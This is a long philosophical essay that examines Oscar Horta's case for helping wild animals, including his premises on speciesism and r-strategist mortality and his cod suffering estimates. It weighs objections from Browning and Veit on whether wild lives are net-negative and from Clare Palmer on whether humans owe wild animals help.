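# Oscar Horta's case for reducing wild animal suffering: the main objections and his replies

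## Horta's argument for helping wild animals

Wild animal suffering is the suffering of sentient animals (those able to have good or bad experiences) that live outside human control. Humans cause some of it, for example by hunting or losing fishing nets at sea, but philosophers who write about the subject mostly focus on natural causes such as hunger, thirst, disease, parasites, bad weather, accidents and other animals. Such suffering troubled Charles Darwin, who told the botanist Asa Gray in 1860 that he could not believe a benevolent God had deliberately created wasps whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars. Until recently, philosophers seldom asked whether humans ought to do anything about it.

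Oscar Horta is Professor of Moral Philosophy at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain and a co-founder of Animal Ethics, a nonprofit that publishes material on the moral consideration of sentient animals. He argues that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, and that we should help these animals where we can do so without causing greater harm. Such help is usually called "intervention", meaning human action in nature for the sake of the animals living there, on any scale from a single rescue to redesigning an ecosystem.

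The argument recurs, with small changes, in papers from 2010 onwards. It has four premises:

1. The interests of sentient animals count morally, and to discount them because of the animal's species is speciesism.
2. Most animals are r-strategists, which have very many offspring and invest little in each. In a stable population, only one offspring per parent survives to adulthood on average.
3. Most animals therefore die young, often painfully and with little time for enjoyment, so suffering outweighs happiness in nature.
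4. We have reason to prevent this harm, as we would if the victims were human, whenever we can do so without causing more harm to others.

If all four are true, we should help wild animals in the ways we already know and look for better ones. The biological part of the argument comes partly from other writers. In *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010), Horta credits the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and the writer Alan Dawrst (a pen name of Brian Tomasik) with seeing that reproductive strategies are the crucial factor.

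### Whose interests count

Speciesism is discrimination against those who do not belong to a certain species. Horta rejects it on the grounds that things can go well or badly for many beings besides humans, so concern for humans alone is arbitrary. In the 2010 paper, he leaves the full case against speciesism to another essay and mostly uses the idea to test objections to helping wild animals. If someone says that altering an ecosystem to help animals is too dangerous, or that we have no right to do it, Horta asks whether they would say the same if humans were starving there. He points out that few people object to agriculture, although it destroys the ecosystem that was there before.

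His recent statements are, if anything, stronger. In September 2025 he said on a vegan podcast from mainland China (*【豆腐国际】Vol.01 Oscar Horta(西班牙道德哲学家)*) that sentience is all that matters. He added that only individuals can suffer, not the species or ecosystems they belong to. In his view, our obligations to domesticated animals, animals living around our towns and wild animals should be equally strong, even though what each group needs from us may differ. He likewise sees no reason to care even slightly more for a person a hundred metres away than for one on another continent.

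That is more than premise 1 requires. A person can think that a frog's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a dog, and still think that the dog's owner owes the dog help that nobody owes the frog. Much of the later dispute is about this difference between whether an animal's pain matters and whether anyone owes the animal help.

### Why most animals die young

Population biologists describe the growth of a population with an equation that Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

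dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of animals, r is the rate at which they multiply when there is room, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can maintain. The population grows almost exponentially while N is small, and growth slows towards zero as N approaches K.

Ecologists named two reproductive strategies after these letters. K-strategists have few offspring and invest heavily in each, through long gestation, feeding and protection. r-strategists have many offspring and invest little or nothing in each. A "strategy" here is a pattern that persists because it passes on genes, not a choice. Many species fall somewhere between the two. But only a small minority of animals, made up of certain mammals and birds, have a single, well-tended infant, while r-strategists include most invertebrates, fishes and amphibians. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and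 20,000 eggs and an American lobster around 8,500. *The Problem of Evil in Nature* (Horta, 2015) cites the sunfish as the record holder among vertebrates, with up to 300 million eggs at a time.

If every parent left two surviving offspring, the population would double each generation and grow about a thousandfold in ten generations. Populations can't keep growing like that for long, so each parent leaves, on average, about one survivor over its lifetime. This is true of both elephants and lobsters, but far more of a lobster's offspring die young.

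Biologists have criticised the theory of r- and K-selection as too simple, and Horta uses it a little loosely, sometimes treating K as a newborn animal's odds of survival when in the equation it is a ceiling on the whole population. Neither point seriously weakens his argument. Horta says he does not endorse the whole theory and relies only on the basic claim that some animals reproduce by maximising the number of their young and others by maximising each one's chance of survival. This claim and the fact that populations are roughly stable are enough to establish premise 2.

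### From early death to a negative balance

Premise 3 needs further support, because the number of deaths doesn't measure the amount of suffering. Horta argues that very short lives contain mostly suffering. The young animals starve, freeze, dry out or get eaten, and parasites may kill them slowly. These deaths are mostly painful, and a life of hours or days offers few chances for anything good. In *Concern for Wild Animal Suffering and Environmental Ethics* (2018), Horta writes that many of these animals experience "little more than the pain of their deaths". Their lives are net-negative, meaning that they contain more bad than good for the animal. Since such animals greatly outnumber the survivors, he concludes that suffering prevails in nature as a whole.

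Horta admits that we cannot feel what a young fish feels, but he thinks we can make informed estimates from what we know about animals' nervous systems and the course of their lives. He also concedes that many eggs never develop into a sentient animal, that some creatures may be only barely sentient when they die, that some deaths are quick, and that a fish that dies before adulthood may still have weeks or months in which to enjoy something. He replies each time that so many animals are involved that suffering still outweighs enjoyment after allowing for these cases.

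Horta illustrates this with the Atlantic cod of the Gulf of Maine. He treats an estimated stock of 33,700 tons as a million adult fish that each lay 2 million eggs. That makes 2 trillion eggs, nearly all of which fail to produce an adult. He assumes that each egg has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a young fish, that each young fish has a one-in-ten chance of being sentient, and that each sentient one suffers for ten seconds before it dies. The result is 200 billion seconds, or roughly 6,300 years, of expected suffering every time the cod breed.

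This striking figure counts only suffering and leaves out any pleasure in the cod's lives. If the cod breed once a year, as Horta's calculation assumes, the million adults together live a million years between one spawning and the next. If those lives were pleasant throughout, a second of dying would have to be about 160 times as bad as an ordinary adult second is good for suffering to outweigh pleasure. Horta's calculation also has males laying eggs, but he calls his assumptions extremely conservative, and they may well be. If every young fish were sentient and took three minutes to die, the suffering would exceed a million years. The example shows that brief agonies can add up to a great deal of suffering, but not whether that suffering outweighs the pleasure, which depends on guesses about sentience, duration and intensity that the paper does not try to settle.

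Horta thinks his argument depends less on premise 3 than its prominence suggests. Even if wild animals were happy on the whole, we would still have reason to help the ones who were not. He told Q and Jojo that he is an egalitarian, not a utilitarian. He wants as little suffering as possible, but he gives special weight to those who are worst off and would reject a better total if it left some individuals in a terrible position. On this view, billions of very bad lives are a serious evil even if good lives elsewhere outweigh them. The balance matters most to a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's good and bad experiences. If happiness prevailed, a utilitarian might fear that large changes to nature would destroy more happiness than they saved, and would have a reason to conserve wild habitats even though some animals fare badly in them. Horta thinks premise 3 removes both concerns.

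### The animals people picture

Horta argues that many people wrongly believe happiness prevails in the wild, a belief he calls the idyllic view. He attributes the mistake to which animals they picture. They usually know that animals starve and kill one another, but they think of tigers, whales and elephants, which are large and have few or no predators, or perhaps of gazelles, which die horribly but may have had good years first. In *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature* (2013), Horta describes the typical mental image as one of "adult, healthy mammals".

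The image of an adult elephant is misleading because most animals are small and most are not mammals. It is also misleading about age. Animal Ethics' *Introduction to wild animal suffering* (2020), a guide that Horta and six colleagues produced, adds that most of the animals alive at any one time are very young, and that people seldom think of newly hatched fish or invertebrates. An adult elephant is unusual because few animals survive to adulthood and few species look after their young.

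This explains why the idyllic view would seem obvious even if it were false, but it is not further evidence that the view is false. Premise 3 still depends on what young animals' lives are like. Horta also does not think that adults, or K-strategists, live in comfort. They too face parasites, injuries, hunger and fear, so there may be ways to improve their lives even where those lives are good overall.

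### What Horta wants people to do

Premise 4 gives a pro tanto reason, one that counts in favour of an act but that other considerations can outweigh. The premise includes the proviso about not causing more harm to others, which shapes Horta's practical programme. That programme is much more cautious than his description of nature might suggest.

Much of what Horta supports already happens. People rescue animals from ponds and frozen lakes, help stranded marine animals, and run centres for sick or orphaned wildlife. Governments vaccinate wild animals and feed them in hard times. They do this mainly for human benefit, to stop diseases from spreading to people or to maintain populations of animals that tourists come to see, but Horta takes the success of these programmes as proof that we could run them for the animals' own sake. Horta and Teran (2023), in *Reducing Wild Animal Suffering Effectively*,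 prioritise rescue from harmful weather, vaccination, and projects for animals that live alongside people in towns. Freiría (2026), in *Nuevas herramientas para ayudar a los animales salvajes*, presents a short documentary from Animal Ethics, together with protocols for public authorities, wildlife rescue centres and anyone else who wants to help.

Horta also wants research in welfare biology, a field Ng proposed in 1995 to study how well or badly the lives of sentient beings go, given how they interact with one another and with their environment. Much of the knowledge this requires already exists. Ecologists know about population dynamics and life histories, and veterinary scientists know how to assess an animal's condition, but researchers seldom combine the two. Horta would begin this work in places that humans have already transformed. The Animal Ethics guide proposes starting with closely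 monitored pilot programmes in urban, suburban and industrial areas, then moving to farmland, and only after that to semi-wild and wild land.

Horta leaves the main problem for later. He concedes that feeding or curing animals today reaches only a small number of them and does not change the reproductive pattern behind most of the suffering. He thinks that would require managing whole environments for the animals' welfare, which nobody yet knows how to do. He does not object to this in principle, and wrote in 2013 that there is no moral reason against altering food cycles when they cause the suffering. But in 2010 he advised advocates to put public debate, opposition to speciesism and research ahead of particular interventions, so that larger ones might one day become possible, and in 2018 he still ranked spreading concern above gaining knowledge. His programme fits the argument oddly, because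 the newly hatched fish and insects that make premise 3 plausible are not the animals that rescue centres treat. The near-term measures matter to him partly for the knowledge and the change of attitude they might bring.

### Where the objections strike

The first group of critics doubts premise 3. They can accept Horta's claims about egg numbers and survival rates and still deny that suffering outweighs happiness, either because early deaths involve less suffering than he supposes or because survivors' lives contain more good.

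Others accept that animals matter but dispute premise 4. On the laissez-faire view, we should not harm wild animals but normally have no duty to help them. The philosopher Clare Palmer supports this view with a contextual argument that duties to help arise from particular relations or past harms, not from sentience alone. This contradicts the equal obligations Horta described in 2025. In *Zoopolis*, the political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka allow some help, but they hold that wild animal communities have rights to territory and self-rule, and that intervention must leave those communities able to govern themselves. This also limits premise 4, though Horta traces the disagreement to premise 3. He thinks Donaldson and Kymlicka can treat wild animals as competent to run their own affairs only because they overlook how few survive.

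Environmental objections challenge either premise 1 or premise 4. Strict ecocentrism holds that wholes such as ecosystems and species are what matters morally, which conflicts with premise 1. Milder ecocentrists grant that animals' interests count but think the value of an ecosystem can outweigh them, and therefore object to premise 4. So do people who value what nature has produced without human help, a position Horta calls naturocentrism. Biocentrists, who believe every living organism matters whether or not it is sentient, extend premise 1 to plants and microbes, and Horta argues that they should agree with him.

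In a final objection, Delon and Purves (2018) accept nearly all of the moral argument, including that suffering gives us a reason to prevent it, but dispute whether the proviso in premise 4 can ever be met. They argue in *Wild animal suffering is intractable* that, because of how ecosystems work, we have no reason to predict that interventions would reduce suffering rather than make it worse. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) answers with a precautionary approach to intervention.

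## Whether wild animals' lives are good on balance

The philosophers Browning and Veit (2023) give the most detailed criticism of premise 3 in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*. They agree with Horta that wild animals' experiences matter, that the idyllic view rests on intuition, and that most animals born are r-strategists. But they name him as one of their targets and say they want to debunk, at least partly, the "hellish" view that has replaced the idyllic one.

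They think wild animals' lives are at least as plausibly good on balance as bad, but they don't claim to know that they are good. They think nobody can settle the matter without measuring how animals of different species and ages feel. Until then, they write, we are "merely trading intuitions".

### Deaths and ordinary days

Writers on wild animal suffering often describe predators tearing animals apart alive, but Browning and Veit reply that most predators kill quickly, often with a bite to the skull or neck, because the prey might otherwise escape. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who regards predation as a grave evil, says the slow kills take a quarter of an hour or more, which is horrible but short compared with a life of several years. Starvation and disease take days or weeks, but Browning and Veit expect longer deaths to be less intense. They conclude that the suffering of dying will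 seldom outweigh the good in an animal's life unless its ordinary days were close to neutral.

They also suspect that shock numbs the pain. The explorer David Livingstone described being caught by a lion as "dreamy" and noticed his injuries only after he escaped. Animals that hyenas eat alive seldom struggle much. In a 1985 experiment by Lester and Fanselow, rats exposed to a cat became less sensitive to pain, and naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids, reversed the effect. Pain helps an animal avoid injury and recover from it, so an animal may do better without pain while it is escaping.

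The experiment is decent evidence that fear can dull pain. But fear is also unpleasant, and we can't tell from the experiment whether a tadpole in a drying pond gets the same relief. Comparing a death with the length of a life also helps least with animals that die very young, where Horta's argument is strongest, because an animal that dies at a week old has had few ordinary days to set against its death. Browning and Veit grant this, but reply that so short a life can't add much suffering to the total.

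Browning and Veit make a similar complaint about the hardships that come before death, arguing that a stress response does not prove a bad experience. Prey animals that live near predators breed less and feed in different places, and some writers infer that they are always afraid. Browning and Veit think they may only be cautious. Laboratory rats and mice do show lasting anxiety after long exposure to predators, but those animals could not escape. Chronic stress also suppresses the immune system, so natural selection has probably kept it uncommon.

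Pleasure gets little attention in this literature. A hungry animal feels bad, but it also enjoys eating and being full, and a cold one can enjoy a warm den. Browning and Veit expect such pairs to be common, because bad feelings drive an animal to fix a problem and good feelings reward it for doing so. They also list play, courtship, social bonds and exploration as sources of pleasure, and cite evidence that birds enjoy singing. They suggest that simply being alive may feel mildly good, since an animal that enjoys existing will try harder to survive.

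The complaint about neglected pleasures is fair, as Horta's original cod calculation shows. But only animals that find food or a den get the pleasure of eating or shelter, and a hatchling that never eats feels hunger but never the pleasure of a meal. The idea that animals feel good by default is a guess, and the opposite is just as easy to guess, because an animal that is always slightly dissatisfied will also keep looking for food.

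### Most lives and most experience

Horta is most concerned with young r-strategists. He wrote in 2010 that the overwhelming majority of animals appear to have "little (or no) happiness". Browning and Veit reply that an animal that dies young can still have enjoyed some of its life. A young fish that a predator eats on its tenth day may have fed and explored during the first nine. It may also be only dimly sentient. A brain capable of intense suffering takes a lot of resources to grow, and if the young die more or less at random, suffering would do little to help them survive. They call this last idea speculative.

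Browning and Veit's best argument grants, for the sake of discussion, that most of these short lives are net-negative. They argue that suffering still need not prevail in nature, because the survivors live so much longer. They rework Horta's cod example. On his 2010 assumptions, 2 million eggs lead to 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days. Two of the young survive and live 16 years each. If the suffering has the maximum intensity of 100 and the adults' lives are barely pleasant, at 0.1, pleasure still outweighs suffering by more than eight to one, by their calculation.

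Browning and Veit's figures actually give a ratio of happiness to suffering of about five to one. The bigger problem is that they compare Horta's 2 million eggs, which come from a single spawning, with two whole lifetimes. If the female spawned five times, happiness and suffering would be about equal, and if she spawned ten times, there would be about twice as much suffering as happiness. They are right, though, that we can't find out how much suffering there is by counting lives.

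Horta had already raised his own estimate, calling the old figures too moderate in *Confutando la Visione Idilliaca della Natura* (Horta 2020), the Italian translation of a 2017 update of his 2010 paper. He now assumes that half the eggs hatch, that nine in ten hatchlings become sentient, and that each of these suffers for ten minutes. On these assumptions, half a million female cod bring about more than 8.5 million years of suffering each time they breed, or 17 years for every year that a female lives. He adds that suffering would still prevail if sentient hatchlings were 17 times rarer. This overlooks the half-million males. Including them reduces the margin to about eight and a half, if a second of dying is as bad as a second of adult life is good. The new estimate is more than a thousand times the old one only because Horta changed his assumptions.

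### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a pair of frogs produces 2,000 eggs over their lifetimes and two of the young survive. A tenth of the other 1,998, about 200 animals, become sentient before they die. If the bad in each of these 200 lives exceeds the good by an amount d, their total net loss is about 200d. Each of the two survivors would then need a net gain of about 100d for the good in the brood's lives to equal the bad.

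| Share of the 1,998 that become sentient | Balance of each short life | What each survivor must gain to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −d | about 10d |
| 10% | −d | about 100d |
| 50% | −d | about 500d |
| 10% | +d | nothing; the total is positive unless each survivor loses more than about 100d |

Whether 100d is a high threshold depends on d. Suppose an hour of dying is as bad as ten ordinary hours are good. If each sentient tadpole suffers for one hour, a survivor needs 1,000 ordinary hours, about six weeks, to offset its share of the suffering. If each tadpole starves for three days at the same intensity, the survivor needs more than eight years of ordinary hours.

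In the first three rows, at least nine in ten of the sentient frogs have net-negative lives, whether or not the survivors' happiness outweighs the suffering. Horta could therefore be right that most lives are net-negative but wrong that suffering exceeds happiness in total. Biologists can count eggs and survivors fairly well, but the result also depends on when sentience begins and what a tadpole's days are like, which they know much less about.

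### Ng's model and its correction

Evolutionary theory once seemed to offer a way around this ignorance. Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, assumed that feelings cost an animal something to produce, and that natural selection favours animals that get the most motivation for that cost. In his model, an animal that reproduces feels enjoyment E at a cost of C_E, and one that fails feels suffering S at a cost of C_S. There are n failures for every success. Selection maximises E + S, the gap between the reward for success and the punishment for failure, within a fixed budget M:

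C_E + nC_S = M

The best way to spend the budget satisfies this condition:

nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

Here E′ and S′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering produced by a small increase in cost. Ng assumed that enjoyment and suffering follow the same concave curve, so each further unit of cost adds less feeling than the one before. Because failures are so common, intense suffering has a high total cost, so each unsuccessful animal suffers less than each successful one enjoys. Ng thought failures were numerous enough that total suffering would still exceed total enjoyment (nS > E), a result he called the Buddhist Premise.

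That last step is mistaken. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, give a counterexample in which feeling equals cost raised to the power 3/4. That curve is concave, yet it makes E equal to n³S. With 100 failures per success, total enjoyment is 10,000 times total suffering. With a power of 1/3, total suffering is ten times total enjoyment, and with a power of 1/2 they are equal. Ng's conclusion follows if the square of the curve is also concave, but there is no obvious biological evidence about whether it is.

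Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, by analogy with perception, since people can tell a 10 cm line from an 11 cm line as easily as a 100 cm line from a 110 cm one. With this curve too, either suffering or enjoyment can predominate. The balance leans more towards suffering in animals with more intense experiences, which probably do not include the hatchlings on which Horta's argument depends. Groff (2019), in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, warned that both the original model and the corrected one are likely to be deeply flawed, and that suffering may well dominate after all.

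Discussion of these cost-balancing models continued in 2026, mainly about the idea that suffering should be mild where it is common and hard to avoid. Sea turtles are a good counterexample, because most hatchlings die, but one that survives may live for another fifty years or more and has to protect its limbs throughout. Natural selection works through the survivors, so the hatchlings that die will have the same sense of pain that serves the survivors. Hunger shouldn't fade because it is common either, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. The idea is more plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little use for pain that makes them protect an injured leg. These are good reasons not to be reassured by the corrected model, but they don't make Ng's original proof valid.

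Horta's argument does not depend on the model. Veit and Browning (2021), in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, write that he and others adopted Ng's presumption that suffering dominates, and he does cite Ng's paper. In 2010, however, he draws on it for the importance of reproductive strategies and for the egg counts for bullfrogs and lobsters. He comes closest to Ng's reasoning in 2015, when he describes pleasure and pain as tools that motivate animals to get what they need, and infers that scarce resources make the balance negative. Even there he relies on how many animals starve or get eaten, not on the resources an animal uses to feel pleasure or pain. The correction therefore removes what looked like independent mathematical support for his view but does not affect his own argument, which still requires evidence about what short lives are like.

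### Horta's earlier replies

Horta does not appear to have answered Browning and Veit in print. The replies below come from papers he wrote before theirs, so they address the objections only in general terms.

In 2015, Horta replied to the point about barely sentient young that even mild suffering adds up over so many individuals. He is right, but mild pleasure adds up in the same way. If hatchlings spend days mildly content and minutes dying, the total could support Browning and Veit's view.

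Horta also counts premature death as a harm. On the account he adopts, death is bad for an animal because it takes away the good experiences the animal would otherwise have had, even if the animal has no idea of its own future. Optimism about adult lives therefore strengthens his case, since the better a survivor's life is, the more each dead tadpole has missed. If a survivor's life in the frog example is worth 100d, the 200 tadpoles have missed about 20,000d in total, far more than everything else in the calculation.

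It is doubtful that the harm of death belongs in the balance at all. Horta noted in 2010 that utilitarians might call including it double counting, because the pleasures an animal misses by dying are already absent from the total. A life cut very short can also contain more good than bad. And a hatchling with hardly any mental life may lose less by dying than an adult would. Horta said that his conclusion about suffering holds even without counting the harm of death.

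His reply about value is much stronger. He argued in 2015 that under several moral theories, including egalitarianism, a positive total would not make the outcome good. Sufficientarians, for instance, want every life to reach a decent minimum. On negative consequentialist theories, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering.

Browning and Veit don't try to refute these theories. They add up pleasure and pain across individuals, as a utilitarian would. They mention the objection that one individual's pleasure can't make up for another's agony, but say they can't attempt to defend a whole ethical framework. Horta therefore has a good answer to anyone who thinks that happy frogs make up for miserable ones, but he still has to show that there are many miserable ones. If most short lives are mildly pleasant, there is plenty of inequality but not a large number of terrible lives. The negative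 theories also have a serious drawback, because they imply that a human society in which almost everyone flourished could not make up for a single person's suffering.

### Johannsen's middle position

Kyle Johannsen, a philosopher who favours large-scale intervention, makes a weaker claim. In *Defending Wild Animal Ethics*, he holds that the vast majority of sentient r-strategists live bad lives, because they face hunger and danger when young and die early and painfully. A life that is bad in his sense may still be barely worth living, and he does not commit himself to the view that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature.

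Johannsen thinks the few animals that reach maturity have lives that are very difficult but probably worth living, because they have had time for good experiences and have learned to manage the dangers around them. Donaldson and Kymlicka credit wild animals with competence much more generally. The philosopher Bob Fischer objects that pain counts for more than pleasure, and that we overlook most of the minor pains in our own lives, such as tiredness and itching, so we probably overrate the lives of adult animals too. Johannsen replies that pain counts for more than pleasure only when it is suffering, meaning pain that greatly bothers the one who feels it. Adults get used to recurring pains and mind them less, but a young animal has not had time to adapt, so the same hunger may be worse for a tadpole than for a frog.

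Horta and Johannsen hold similar views about animals that survive to adulthood. In the updated paper, Horta grants that adult lives plausibly contain more enjoyment than suffering, and denies only that this makes up for the deaths of the young. Most of the disagreement is therefore about animals in their first days or weeks. Johannsen infers from these young animals' high risk of being eaten that they are often on the run or on the lookout, which is probably true. But Browning and Veit say we don't know whether being on the lookout feels bad.

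This uncertainty will be hard to remove. Veit and Browning want to extend the methods that welfare scientists use on captive animals to wild animals, and researchers have already published a protocol for assessing free-roaming horses. But horses are large mammals with few young, and it is much harder to imagine assessing a newly hatched cod in this way.

### If most wild lives were good

Horta, Johannsen, and Browning and Veit all think that we could have reason to help wild animals even if suffering did not outweigh well-being in nature. A fox with mange does not benefit from other foxes being healthy. Browning and Veit write that nature contains a great deal of suffering, whether or not it dominates, and that we should not just ignore it. They regard vaccinating animals, rescuing them from disasters, raising orphans and providing food in hard times as the least risky ways to help.

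The balance matters much more when we are deciding how many animals there should be. Preventing births looks like a benefit if most wild lives are net-negative, and some writers have even defended habitat loss on these grounds, but it prevents a great deal of happiness if most lives are good. *Core Concepts*, a guide from the research nonprofit Wild Animal Initiative, therefore treats whether the affected animals have net-positive lives as crucial for judging large interventions. In either case, Browning and Veit would rather remove the causes of suffering than the animals, because the animals can then have good lives.

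If wild animals' lives are good, mistakes would also do more harm, since an intervention with unforeseen effects could take away pleasures that nobody had considered. Browning and Veit want more caution for this reason. Their concern supports testing a vaccine carefully before giving it to foxes, but it doesn't justify leaving them sick unless we owe wild animals no help in the first place.

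## Whether we owe wild animals help

Clare Palmer's book *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010) opens with two cases, which the philosopher Trevor Hedberg recounts in *Animals, Relations, and the Laissez-Faire Intuition*. In 2007, thousands of migrating wildebeest drowned while trying to cross the Mara River in Kenya at a dangerous spot. Nobody thought the tourists who watched should have helped the animals find a safer crossing. Two years later, people were quick to condemn a Buckinghamshire family that had neglected 146 horses, ponies and donkeys, 32 of which died. Palmer wants to explain how people could be right to react so differently.

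Palmer does not think the wildebeest's suffering matters less. In a 2011 summary of her book, she argues that what we owe animals depends on our relations with them as well as their capacities. She therefore finds it too restricted to infer, as many writers do, from animals' shared capacity for pain that we owe a house cat and a Scottish wildcat the same concern. She can accept Horta's premise 1 and still deny that anyone had to help the wildebeest.

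### Palmer's contextual view

Palmer (2015), in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals*, gives a compact version of the argument:

1. Sentient animals matter morally, so we should not harm them, wherever they live.
2. Harming an animal makes it worse off than it would have been without us. Not helping it only leaves it as it would have been without us.
3. A duty not to harm therefore doesn't bring with it a general duty to help, whether the one in need is an animal or a human.
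4. Duties to help come from particular relations, such as having made someone dependent on us or having caused their plight.
5. We have no such relation with truly wild animals, which humans have not bred, trapped or confined and which live relatively independently of people.

It follows that we need not dig animals out of snowdrifts, bring them water in a drought or save them from predators.

Step 4 relies on a comparison with parents, who owe their own children care that they don't owe other children, although all children have similar capacities. Palmer thinks that people who breed a dependent animal take on a similar obligation. *Palmer, Chap 5*, Ned Hettinger's teaching notes on her book, mentions cows that can give birth only by caesarean section and laboratory mice that breeders have made prone to cancer. This reasoning doesn't oblige people to help wildebeest cross rivers, because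 people didn't make them bad at it.

Two thought experiments support step 3. Robert Nozick imagined ten Robinson Crusoes who work alone on separate islands for two years and then learn by radio that some are much better off than others. Nozick thought the poorest had no claim of justice on the rest. Thomas Pogge imagined badly off people on Venus whom we could help with little sacrifice. He thought that ignoring them would not be unjust, because we did not contribute to their misery. Palmer says the same about ignoring a starving wild animal.

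Palmer does not cite Horta in the 2015 paper, and she names Jeff McMahan as the interventionist. But she argues against a view that Horta shares, and her conclusion contradicts his.

### What the view permits

Palmer thinks helping wild animals is usually allowed but not obligatory. She does not appeal to the value of wildness, and she rejects the argument that we know too little to help. She writes that we can reasonably expect some measures to relieve more suffering than they cause, and lists vaccination against very painful diseases, contraceptives for fast-growing populations, and mercy killing. On whether we know enough to help, she is closer to Horta than to Delon and Purves.

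Palmer does forbid some help. Suppose a natural disease will wipe out a herd of elk unless someone kills a few of them to create a buffer zone. According to Hettinger's notes *Palmer, Ch 8*, Palmer thinks it would be wrong to kill those few, because we would be harming some animals to help others that we have no duty to help. If the disease came from livestock, we would have to kill them, since some elk would then die from human activity whatever we did, and it is better that fewer die. A permission to help would therefore not cover every large intervention Horta might one day favour, even one that reduced suffering overall.

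In one passage, Palmer writes that on her view we have "no reason" to try to reduce overall suffering in nature, even if we could succeed. This goes further than her argument allows, because we can have a reason to help without having a duty to. In her own example, someone who comes across an injured squirrel has no duty to help it, but has a weak reason to, because a compassionate person would. Horta claims only a pro tanto reason in premise 4, so Palmer has partly granted the premise, at least for suffering that we encounter directly.

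Climate change complicates step 5. If humans have damaged the habitats of most wild animals, most of them may now have a claim to help. Palmer accepts that this could make her view much more demanding, but says the argument would still hold. She expects these duties to be weaker than those we owe to animals we have bred, because the effects of climate change are less intentional and harder to trace. She also sees no point in help that would not work. In *Should We Offer Assistance to Both Wild and Domesticated Animals?* (2018), she adds habitat destruction and captivity as possible sources of special obligations.

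Palmer's argument supports a narrower duty to help wild animals than Horta's does, because a duty to make up for one harm need not extend to every other harm the same animal suffers. Most young cod would die within days even in a stable climate, and Palmer's argument gives us no duty to prevent those deaths.

### The drowning child

Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond is a hard test for Palmer. A passer-by who has never met the child and did not cause the accident appears, on steps 3 and 4, to have no duty to rescue the child. Yet Palmer thinks we should help people in distant countries because, following Pogge, she holds that the rich are partly responsible for their poverty. Hettinger points out the bizarre result in the notes *Palmer, Ch 7*: we must help a starving child on the other side of the world but not one drowning in front of us.

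Palmer answers that humans form a single community. They communicate, justify themselves to one another, trade, cooperate and run political institutions together, and she argues that these relations give each of us a weak duty to help any other human in need. In 2015 she added that the connections between nearly all people benefit some and cause suffering to others.

This implies that we must save the drowning child, but for an odd reason. Hedberg points out that no global community existed many centuries ago, and passers-by surely had to rescue drowning children then. He also notes that Pogge's example counts against Palmer. Pogge says that ignoring the people on Venus, who have no ties to us, would violate a duty of beneficence, though not a duty of justice. Nozick was writing only about justice. Hedberg's simplest objection is also his best. We should save the child because the child will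 otherwise die, not because trade and political institutions connect us.

Catia Faria (2015) replied to Palmer in the same journal issue, in *Disentangling Obligations of Assistance*. Faria shares Horta's view of r-strategists and cites him for it, but her argument against Palmer is her own. She asks what the "entanglement" between humans consists of. If it means that other people caused the harm, we would owe nothing to victims of earthquakes and many diseases. If it means taking part in communication, trade and politics, we would owe nothing to people who cannot do so because of a disability.

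Palmer could include these people anyway, but she would then need a reason to leave out animals that cannot take part. The charge of speciesism has some force here, but little against the five steps themselves, which are about relations and do not refer to species.

Faria also considers a third reading, on which social connections may make some people worse off than others, and equality then requires us to help the worst off, whatever the cause. She replies that equality should cover everyone whose life can go well or badly, including wild animals, and that wild animals are among the worst off.

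Faria's last test involves two buttons that we can press without any sacrifice. Button A makes all humans immune to every lethal cancer, while button B protects only those with whom we are entangled. Faria says that on Palmer's view we must press B but may refuse to press A, which most people would find absurd. Palmer could answer that the two buttons do the same thing, since she counts all humans as entangled. But the example works if A also protects Pogge's Venusians, because it is very hard to believe that we may refuse to protect them when doing so requires no sacrifice.

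Faria repeats the points about natural disasters and cost-free help in *Relationality*, a chapter of her later book *Animal Ethics in the Wild*.

### A weak duty to help

Hedberg thinks Palmer's arguments support a different conclusion, which he calls the Gradient View. On this view, we should not harm wild animals, and we have a weak duty to help them, which usually applies when their need is great and the burden on us is small. The duty is stronger when we have made the animals worse off. In a 2013 paper that Faria quotes, Palmer mentions a similar version of her own view, with much weaker duties towards those with whom we have no ties, but says she has no space to develop it.

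Suppose a predator has left a squirrel dying slowly, and a passer-by could kill it quickly and almost painlessly. Palmer thinks it is not wrong to walk on, although a virtuous person would stop. Hedberg doubts that an appeal to virtue is enough, because someone who admires wild ecosystems might think it virtuous not to meddle. He would say that the passer-by has a duty to help. If a car had hit the squirrel, Palmer would agree that even someone who was not driving had a weak duty to help, because we all benefit from the roads.

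The Gradient View seems better than Palmer's. It explains why we must rescue the child without appealing to a global community. It also keeps what was plausible in her book, because it still implies that an owner who starves a horse does something worse than a tourist who watches wildebeest drown.

But it doesn't establish the equal obligations to wild and domesticated animals that Horta described in 2025. Faria comes closest to defending them. She argues that a leg injury is equally bad whether another person or a falling tree causes it, so the cause can't affect how much the victim's interests matter. That is true, but a parent can owe more to their own child than to another child whose interests are equally strong. Faria allows for this, saying that parents' reasons to help their own children might simply be stronger than their reasons to help others.

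A weak duty is enough to require us to vaccinate animals or rescue them from a flood when this takes little sacrifice. It probably can't require anything as demanding as redesigning an ecosystem, unless the animals' need is great enough to outweigh the sacrifice. Faria thinks it often is. She argues that even moral theories that let people decline to make large sacrifices tend to make an exception for catastrophes, and she believes wild animals live in one. Her argument for demanding interventions therefore depends on how bad wild animals' lives are.

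### What Horta says about having no obligation

In a 2013 paper, Horta spent one sentence on the view that we have no obligation to wild animals, saying he agreed with Donaldson and Kymlicka's refutation of it in *Zoopolis*. Later in the paper he applied his usual test, that we would not accept a hands-off approach if humans needed the help. This is an effective reply to people who would help any human but no wild animal, but not to Palmer, who claims to apply the same principle to both. Replying to her also requires showing that her account of the human community fails, which Faria and Hedberg do.

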